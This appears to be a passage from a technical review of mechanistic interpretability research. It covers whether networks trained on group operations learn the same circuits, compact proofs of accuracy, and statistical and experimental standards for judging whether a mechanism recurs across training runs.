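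Chughtai and colleagues used this task to test strong and weak universality. They defined strong universality as similarly trained networks learning the same features and circuits, and weak universality as networks learning only the same principles. They trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and concluded that every network used the algorithm they had proposed. But 50 networks of the same architecture trained on S5 differed in which irreps they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

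Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and design but reached a different explanation, based on cosets. One coset in S5 contains the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to position 2. According to the summary in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), the two inputs to a unit cancel when the right answer belongs to the unit's coset. When it doesn't, the unit can fire and favour answers outside the coset. Many units combined leave only the right answer.

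Wu and colleagues showed that both sides had described the same units correctly. They found that each unit uses a pair of vectors from a small set that the irrep's matrices permute. For a common irrep of S5, this set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. They proved that a unit's response to one input has this form exactly when it uses a single irrep and treats all members of a coset alike, which are the two properties the earlier researchers had found.

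The earlier accounts did not fully explain how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLU units multiply matrices, and many choices of weights fit the coset account without giving the right answers. In Wu and colleagues' explanation, each active unit changes an answer's logit according to how closely two of the vectors line up under that answer, and the closest alignment reduces the logit most. For the right answer, the alignment is closest when the two vectors are the same, and the units for those pairs are inactive.

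This explanation also accounts for something that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, which is why networks learn one irrep of S5 much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors for the more frequently learned irrep has five members, which requires 25 units, while the other's has ten and requires 100.

### Compact proofs

Stander and colleagues had tested their account by intervening on the network, but Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction from a model that they knew did not fit the account. They therefore tried a different test, a *compact proof*. It turns an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input:

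1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's logit beats the others in the idealised version.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits differ from these.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program measures how much the real network differs from the explanation. The guarantee covers only the network's answers, but it supports the explanation because the program saves time by relying on the structure the explanation describes.

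Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S5. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks had essentially perfect accuracy. The program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for most of the others, and the program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

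In many of the failed cases, inspection showed that the network did depart from the explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no unit. The coset account's failure is weaker evidence, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have used worst-case assumptions more often than necessary.

All 100 networks used single irreps and treated members of the same coset alike. If these properties were the only criteria, all of the networks would share a mechanism, but the fuller explanation is confirmed for fewer than half.

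### Random selection of irreps

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that some variation between networks is to be expected. They studied two-layer networks that square each unit's input instead of applying ReLU, and used an approximation that holds while the logits are small. When training starts from random weights, each unit almost surely ends up using a single irrep, together with its mirror image if it has one.

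For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, they also proved that a unit is equally likely to learn any non-trivial irrep. Each unit learns the irrep that is strongest in its starting weights. The two inputs' wave shifts are also independent, which is Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' condition for a torus.

Strong universality can fail for individual units but still hold for a whole layer. If each unit's frequency is random, we can't expect corresponding units in two networks to have the same one. But a very wide layer will contain every frequency in nearly equal amounts, so two such layers will have almost the same collection of features.

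For other groups, He and colleagues have only observed which irreps networks choose. In their networks, irreps with larger matrices were more common among the units, apparently because those irreps start with more of the random initial weight. Chughtai and colleagues found that the irrep of S5 with the largest matrices never appeared in 50 networks. The two studies used different activation functions and training methods, and one counted units while the other counted networks, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that the choice of irreps depends on training as well as on the task.

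### Which disagreements are about facts

Each verdict depends on a level of detail and a set of ignored differences, which the papers mostly leave implicit.

| Verdict | Level of detail | Differences ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and Pizza are two algorithms (Zhong and colleagues) | How logits and gradients depend on the inputs | Frequencies, number of circles, individual units |
| They are one algorithm (McCracken and colleagues) | Strategy of the whole network | Frequencies and the circuit for each one |
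| They share a first-layer representation (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) | Preactivations of units with the same frequency | Frequencies and reversible linear maps; for Betti numbers, any stretching or bending |
| Networks share principles but not features (Chughtai and colleagues) | An algorithm using irreps for the first part, the chosen irreps for the second | Choice of irreps for the first part only; coordinates of the matrices for both |
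| Networks share coset circuits (Stander and colleagues) | Elements that each unit treats alike | Choice of cosets and exact weights |
| Many networks share one type of circuit (Wu and colleagues) | Pairs of vectors and how the units combine them | Choice of irreps, scaling and small errors |

Zhong et al. and McCracken et al. both accept that different circuits can handle a single frequency. They disagree only about the standard for deciding whether those circuits count as two algorithms.

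Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' claim that the Clock does not occur in practice is empirical. The evidence favours their claim for the first layer, where even a model published as a Clock has the disc, although some units in learned-attention networks also contain a small Clock-like term that depends on a + b as a whole. The evidence about the outputs is less clear. Zhong and colleagues found that Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the activity of units in a Clock did, and argued that the logits must too. Following one circle through the published Clock, from the first layer to the logits, should show where the dependence on a − b disappears, if it does.

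The dispute between the irrep and coset accounts was also partly about facts. The two sets of observations about single units were compatible, but neither account fully explained how the units produce an answer. Wu and colleagues fully explain this for many of the networks, but not all.

Whether strong universality fails depends on which differences count. Chughtai and colleagues count the choice of irreps as a real difference, while all three papers on modular addition ignore the choice of frequency. There is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. If we multiply every number by 17 modulo 59, sums still come out right, and a circle with frequency 1 becomes a circle with frequency 17, so changing a single frequency only renames the numbers. But no renaming of the rearrangements in S5 can turn an irrep of single numbers into one of four-by-four matrices. Even for modular addition,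 a renaming is guaranteed to work for only one circle at a time, so two networks with several frequencies each may have no single renaming that matches them all.

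## Deciding whether a mechanism recurs across training runs

Researchers can disagree about what many networks have in common partly because several explanations can fit even one network. If two explanations pass every test on the network they came from, training more networks might show which one to believe, depending on how we test the new networks.

### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network can meet the usual criteria. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as "exclusive or", keeping the networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation.

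In experiments, two strategies for identifying a network's mechanism both failed to give a unique answer. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then works out which logic gate each part implements. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for activations that encode its variables, using a causal test called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Incompatible explanations passed this test. The problem persisted with larger networks, longer training, added noise and training on several tasks.

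A network built by hand can show how one circuit has several interpretations. Suppose one middle unit outputs 1 when at least one input is true, another outputs 1 when both are, and the network subtracts the second from the first. If 1 stands for "true" in both units, they compute "or" and "and". But the network doesn't determine which value stands for "true" in each unit, so there are four readings.

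| First unit | Second unit | The output is true when |
|---|---|---|
| Or | And | The first is true and the second is false |
| Not-or | And | Both are false |
| Or | Not-and | Both are true |
| Not-or | Not-and | The first is false and the second is true |

All four explanations fit every activation on every input. We could treat them as one by ignoring which value means "true", but we would then have to state that we permit this transformation too.

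*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* investigates when a network contains several circuits with the same function, again using small perceptrons and Boolean tasks. Widening the hidden layer significantly increased the number of these circuits. Methods that encourage sparse networks, such as penalising large weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness, so they are unlikely to ensure that a circuit is unique. Task complexity strongly predicted uniqueness. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits. A network can therefore contain many more circuits than mechanisms.

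*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found competing circuits in GPT-2 for the indirect-object task. The researchers looked for *sheaves*, which are circuits that still do the task when every connection outside them carries zero. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, and both were 100% accurate. They shared only 96 connections, though random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

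Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist when the model runs normally. But when they removed the first sheaf and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a lot, or the rest of the network interferes with the second sheaf. The second sheaf's success in isolation is therefore weak evidence that the intact model uses it.

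In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using rare words for some circuits and common words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the word groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions with the same group of words gave different circuits. If a circuit's connections vary this much within one model, finding different connections in a second training run can't by itself show that the mechanism did not recur.

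### What a test must be able to find

Suppose two explanations, E1 and E2, both pass our checks on one network. Recurrence can favour E1 only if our test can show that E1 recurs in new runs and E2 does not. Comparing the runs with each other may not be enough to show this.

To see why, let E1 be "the network adds a and b first" and E2 be "the network adds b and c first". Suppose we train ten networks, and either they all turn out like P or they all turn out like Q.

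| Test | All ten runs like P | All ten runs like Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs with the same outputs | 100% | 100% |
| Average regression score between middle layers | 100% | 100% |
| IIA for a + b, using the best single unit | 100% | 10% |
| IIA for b + c, using the best single unit | 10% | 100% |

The first two tests give the same results whichever explanation is right. We can express this as a ratio:

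support for E1 over E2 = probability of the result if E1 holds / probability of the result if E2 holds

The ratio for the first two rows is 1, however many networks we train. Comparisons of functions and whole layers don't take an explanation as input, so they can show that the runs match one another but not which explanation fits the runs.

For layers, we could get round this by building one reference network that follows E1 and another that follows E2, then comparing each run with both. Sun and Toneva's hand-written algorithms could serve as these references. Comparing outputs would still not distinguish the explanations, because both references add correctly, but a regression would match R to P and not to Q. The test would then depend on the explanations, because we used them to choose the references. It would also have the faults of the measure we use. For example, the version of P with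 eleven copies of c follows E1 exactly, but its linear CKA is 0.60 with P and 0.52 with Q, which barely separates the explanations.

Tests of named variables or circuit roles meet the requirement directly, as long as we restrict the alignment maps, since unrestricted maps could let both explanations pass on every run. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) is a good example of such testing. They trained language models to track three or five objects through up to 100 successive rearrangements. Before examining the models, they worked out how each of four algorithms would appear in a model's internals.

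| Algorithm | How it combines the rearrangements | What we should see in successive layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One at a time, from the left | Each layer handles one more rearrangement |
| Parallel | All together | The whole sequence is done after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Neighbours first, then pairs of pairs | Each layer doubles the length handled |
| Parity-associative | Works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then combines the rest as above | Odd or even is known early, and the rest follows by doubling |

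For 100 rearrangements, the sequential algorithm needs about 100 layers and the associative algorithm about seven. Li and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. In the first, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, restored the original activity over part of the sequence at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. In the second, they trained probes to read the current order of the objects from each layer. The models fell into two groups, associative and parity-associative, and both tests always put a given model in the same group. They found no evidence of the other two algorithms.

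Because the four predictions differ, every run could count against some of the candidates. Li and colleagues caution that matching a prediction is necessary but not sufficient for following an algorithm. An unlisted algorithm might make the same predictions.

Retraining can also reveal that an explanation passed a test by accident. The enlarged version of Q passes a test of a + b only because an idle unit holds a copy of b. If we retrained the network twenty times and the idle copy appeared in only a few runs, b + c would pass every time and a + b only occasionally. This method works only if the accident varies between runs while the mechanism stays the same. In a transformer, the residual stream often carries early information to later layers, so a spare copy of b might be there in every run.

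### When recurrence is misleading

Two different mechanisms may each recur across training runs. In Li and colleagues' experiments, some runs learned the associative algorithm and others the parity-associative one, even when only the order of the training data differed. We can then ask how often each algorithm appears, but we can't infer from recurrence alone which one a particular model uses. The Clock and the Pizza may also both recur, if they are in fact distinct algorithms.

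The problem is worse if both explanations pass in every run, as they would if each network ran P and Q side by side and averaged the answers. More runs of the same kind would not help, so we would need another test, such as disabling one half to see how the network's answers change.

A vague explanation may recur across training runs only because the task requires it. Every network that accurately adds three numbers computes a + b + c, so "the network computes the total" passes the test in every run. More generally, if explanation E2 implies explanation E1, then E1 passes in every run where E2 does, so it recurs at least as often. Choosing the explanation that recurs most often would therefore favor vague explanations. To avoid this, we should state competing explanations at the same level of detail and check that a network could do the task and still fail the test.

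Some coarse claims about mechanisms hold across training runs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed. For the indirect-object task, they replaced the outputs of a few attention heads with the outputs those heads produced on a sentence that called for a different name. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose replacement made the model switch to that name on more than 90% of prompts.

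| Smallest set of heads | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| One | 2 |
| Two | 4 |
| Three | 3 |
| Five, though a set of three or four may exist | 1 |

All ten runs were between 91% and 99% accurate. The claim that one head carries the answer holds in two runs, while the claim that at most five of the 144 heads carry it holds in all ten. The second claim is less specific, but the task doesn't guarantee it. On a different task, induction, the search found no sufficient set smaller than twelve heads.

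A real mechanism may also be rare. *Memorize or generalize?* (2018) describes an experiment in which 50,000 recurrent networks learned eight small lookup tables and then had to apply two of them in a row. The networks only occasionally found a way of combining the tables that also worked on inputs missing from their training. If a mechanism appears in one run out of a thousand, there is a 98% chance that none of twenty new runs will have it. Failure to recur is therefore evidence against a claim about networks in general, but much weaker evidence against an explanation of the network in which researchers first found the mechanism, since that network may be one of the rare ones.

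Finally, a structure can recur without contributing to the behaviour we want to explain. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how mechanisms form during training, gives the example of selectivity, the tendency of units to respond to particular kinds of input. Selectivity turned out to be a remnant of early training and an unreliable guide to how well-performing models work. A probe could find such a remnant in run after run, so the test of each run should include an intervention.

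### Planning the runs and the controls

These problems suggest a procedure for choosing between explanations:

1. State the claim, the rivals and the threshold for a pass before testing new runs.
2. Train runs that differ in random seed and data order, and also in architecture if the claim covers more than one.
3. Test every rival on every run, with the same family of maps and the same amount of searching.
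4. Apply the same tests to networks with random weights and to networks with a known different mechanism.
5. Report all the runs, including those that fail the tests or never learn the task.

A claim that a mechanism recurs across training runs has to specify what should recur. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possibilities. Components in two models might do the same job, sit at similar depths, appear at similar points in training, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. Trott examined attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds of each. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably more, so they recur in timing and only partly in position. Trott measured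 where the heads attend, and notes that this isn't enough to establish what they do.

Writing claims down in advance is practical even for larger models. He and colleagues registered claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" for seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, and recorded the candidate heads and the expected number of interventions for each claim. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of those. Most of these claims came from a search and a pilot on the same models, so the high success rate shows that the method can confirm a well-chosen claim, but not that claims usually carry over to new models.

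Many studies skip the second step. As *Position* points out, researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it exists in a model trained with another seed. Data order matters too, since changing it was enough to switch the algorithm in Li and colleagues' models. Changing the architecture tests a broader claim, so failing to find the mechanism in a different architecture doesn't count against a claim about one architecture.

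Testing every rival explanation equally prevents a favourite from winning just because researchers searched harder for it. Searching also inflates scores. A search by He and colleagues proposed sets of heads, and they collected 855 claims that were false for every set. The search's own estimates made 151 of these claims look true. We should therefore choose the heads or fit the maps on one set of inputs and score them on another.

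We should also repeat the extraction within each run, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did three times for each group of words. Otherwise, we can't separate differences between networks from noise in the method. Repetition is especially important for explanations that use dictionary features, since *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the share of features with a match between dictionaries trained from different seeds fell from 92% to 55% as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,768 features.

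Comparisons with random networks show how easily a test passes when there is no learned mechanism to find. Comparisons with networks known to use a different mechanism show whether the test can detect a difference, which is important when the conclusion is that all the runs are alike. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports strikingly similar large-scale structure in four training runs, but acknowledges a tension between the goals of finding universal structure and detecting real differences between seeds.

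Bayat Makou and colleagues built such a control for their copying task. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six models, disabling components confirmed that the two behaviours relied on different groups of components, and the circuit comparison then detected the difference. This makes their negative result for rare and common words more convincing, though the control involved a larger difference than the one they were looking for.

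One random control may not be enough. As a control, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled randomly chosen attention heads, matched by layer to the heads of a proposed circuit. In Pythia 1B, the first random choice gave a score of 36%, but eight further choices averaged 8%. In OLMo 1B, the first choice was typical. A researcher who ran the control only once could not tell whether the result was typical.

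Leaving out failures can also change the conclusion. The comparison of Clocks and Pizzas, for example, left out networks that learned the task without placing the numbers on circles. A recurrence rate from such a sample applies only to networks that use circles, which are a minority of the networks that can do the task.

### How many runs are enough

If an explanation passes in every run, its recurrence rate could still be well below 100%. Suppose the true rate is p. The chance of n passes in n independent runs is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

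lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

If all five runs pass, the 95% lower bound on the true pass rate is 0.55, because a lower rate would produce five passes in a row less than 5% of the time.

| Passes | Lower bound on the recurrence rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.78 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

Five matching runs are therefore compatible with a mechanism that nearly half of all runs lack. The same reasoning gives an upper bound when something never appears. The irrep with the largest matrices was absent from all 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S5, so its rate under those conditions is probably below 6%. The uncertainty can be very wide when something appears in only some runs. If one head is enough in two of ten Pythia runs, the 95% lower bound on the true rate is 4% and the 95% upper bound is 51%.

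Choosing between two explanations requires a different calculation, which counts only the runs where one passes and the other fails. If neither explanation had an advantage, each of these runs would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that five such runs would all favour E1 is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. With only three such runs, the chance is 12.5%, even if E1 passed in all twenty runs tested.

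These figures also assume that the test makes no mistakes. A test that passes 80% of networks lacking the mechanism would pass five out of five about a third of the time, even if the mechanism never occurred. We have to estimate this error rate from the null comparisons, and a small number of them leaves the same kind of uncertainty. If five null networks all fail the test, the rate of false passes could still be as high as 45%.

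Each verdict on a run needs enough prompts, too. For a set of heads that succeeds on a share μ of prompts, He and colleagues derive the minimum average number of interventions needed to establish that μ exceeds a threshold τ with an error rate of α:

minimum = log(1/α) / [μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))]

The denominator measures the average evidence one intervention provides about whether the success rate is μ or only τ. With a threshold of 90% and an error rate of 5%, a set that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 180 interventions, while one that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,200. When the success rate is close to the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

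Researchers commonly test a fixed number of prompts and accept a claim about a mechanism if the estimate meets a threshold. He and colleagues found that with 100 prompts, this method accepted 38% of false claims that missed the threshold by at most two percentage points. With 2,000 prompts, it still accepted 15%. Runs close to the threshold could therefore appear to have different mechanisms only because of sampling error. Using more prompts reduces this error, but testing one network on 5,000 prompts still provides evidence from only one run.

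Independence is harder to guarantee, because runs with different seeds usually share their training data, and shared pretraining can have an even larger effect. Li and colleagues found that Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly whether or not they were pretrained. If we fine-tuned one pretrained Pythia model twenty times and got the associative algorithm every time, we would have good evidence about fine-tuning that model, but the result would mislead us about transformers in general.

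Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict artificial text with a topic structure always went on to learn the associative algorithm. Training first on parity (odd or even) led models to the parity-associative algorithm, and even converted pretrained Pythia models to it. Training first on random text made no difference. Unlike a count of runs, these experiments help explain why a mechanism recurs.

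We can roughly correct for shared origins by calculating an effective number of runs. If n runs fall into groups of m with a common starting model, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose we fine-tune each of five pretrained models four times. If the outcomes of runs from the same pretrained model have a correlation of 0.5, the twenty runs provide about as much information as eight independent runs. If all twenty pass, the lower bound on the pass rate is then about 0.69, compared with 0.86 for twenty independent runs. With a correlation of 1, the twenty runs provide only as much information as five. We can't estimate the correlation from the results if every run passes, so it is safer to report the number of pretrained models alongside the number of runs.

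### Why pairwise matches don't define groups

Instead of testing runs against an explanation, researchers might compare them with each other and count a mechanism as recurring if the runs form one group. This can fail because similarity above a threshold isn't transitive, as the chain of networks between P and Q showed. Suppose three runs represent a quantity along directions at 0, 30 and 60 degrees in the same plane, and two runs match if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.8. The run at 30 degrees matches both of the others, with a cosine of about 0.87, but those two don't match each other because their cosine is 0.5.

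| Runs | Angle between them | Cosine | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 30° | 30° | 0.87 | Yes |
| 30° and 60° | 30° | 0.87 | Yes |
| 0° and 60° | 60° | 0.50 | No |

If we link every matching pair, all three runs form one group and the mechanism seems to recur in three runs out of three. If we instead compare each run with the one at 0 degrees, it recurs in only two. If we require every pair in a group to match, the middle run can join either of the others but not both, and we can't tell from the data which to choose. Adding a run at 90 degrees would extend the linked group to four, although the cosine between its first and last members would be zero.

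Comparing each run's direction with that of one reference run can ensure that all the directions are similar to each other, if the threshold is strict enough. Two directions that are each within an angle θ of the reference are at most 2θ apart, and cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the reference can therefore have a cosine as low as 0.28 with each other. To guarantee at least 0.8 between every pair, each direction needs a cosine of at least √0.9, or about 0.95, with the reference.

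Counting pairs also exaggerates the amount of evidence. Twenty runs make 190 pairs, but a single unusual run can cause 19 of them to fail. The lower bounds above apply to runs, not pairs.

Testing each run against E1 and E2 gives a definite count of the runs that fit each explanation, without having to group the runs. Two runs that both pass the test for E1 may still differ considerably in other ways. Those differences matter if we want to swap activity between the runs, but not if we claim only that both follow E1.

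### Minimum standards for different purposes

Transferring an explanation to one other network doesn't require recurrence, since we can test that network directly. The other two purposes need more runs, each for a different reason.

| Purpose | What to test | Which networks to test | Null comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferring an explanation to another network | The explanation's variables or roles in the new network, by intervention, on the inputs of interest | The new network | Random networks of the same design |
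| Choosing between explanations | Every rival, at the same level of detail and with the same restricted maps | Enough independent runs for at least five to separate the rivals, more if those runs disagree | Random networks, and networks known to follow each rival |
| Claiming a general regularity | An explanation that a network could fail while still doing the task | Independent runs from a stated population: 20 passes of 20 for a rate of at least 0.86, or 59 of 59 for 0.95, with varied data and architectures if the claim covers them | Random networks, and networks known to do the task differently |
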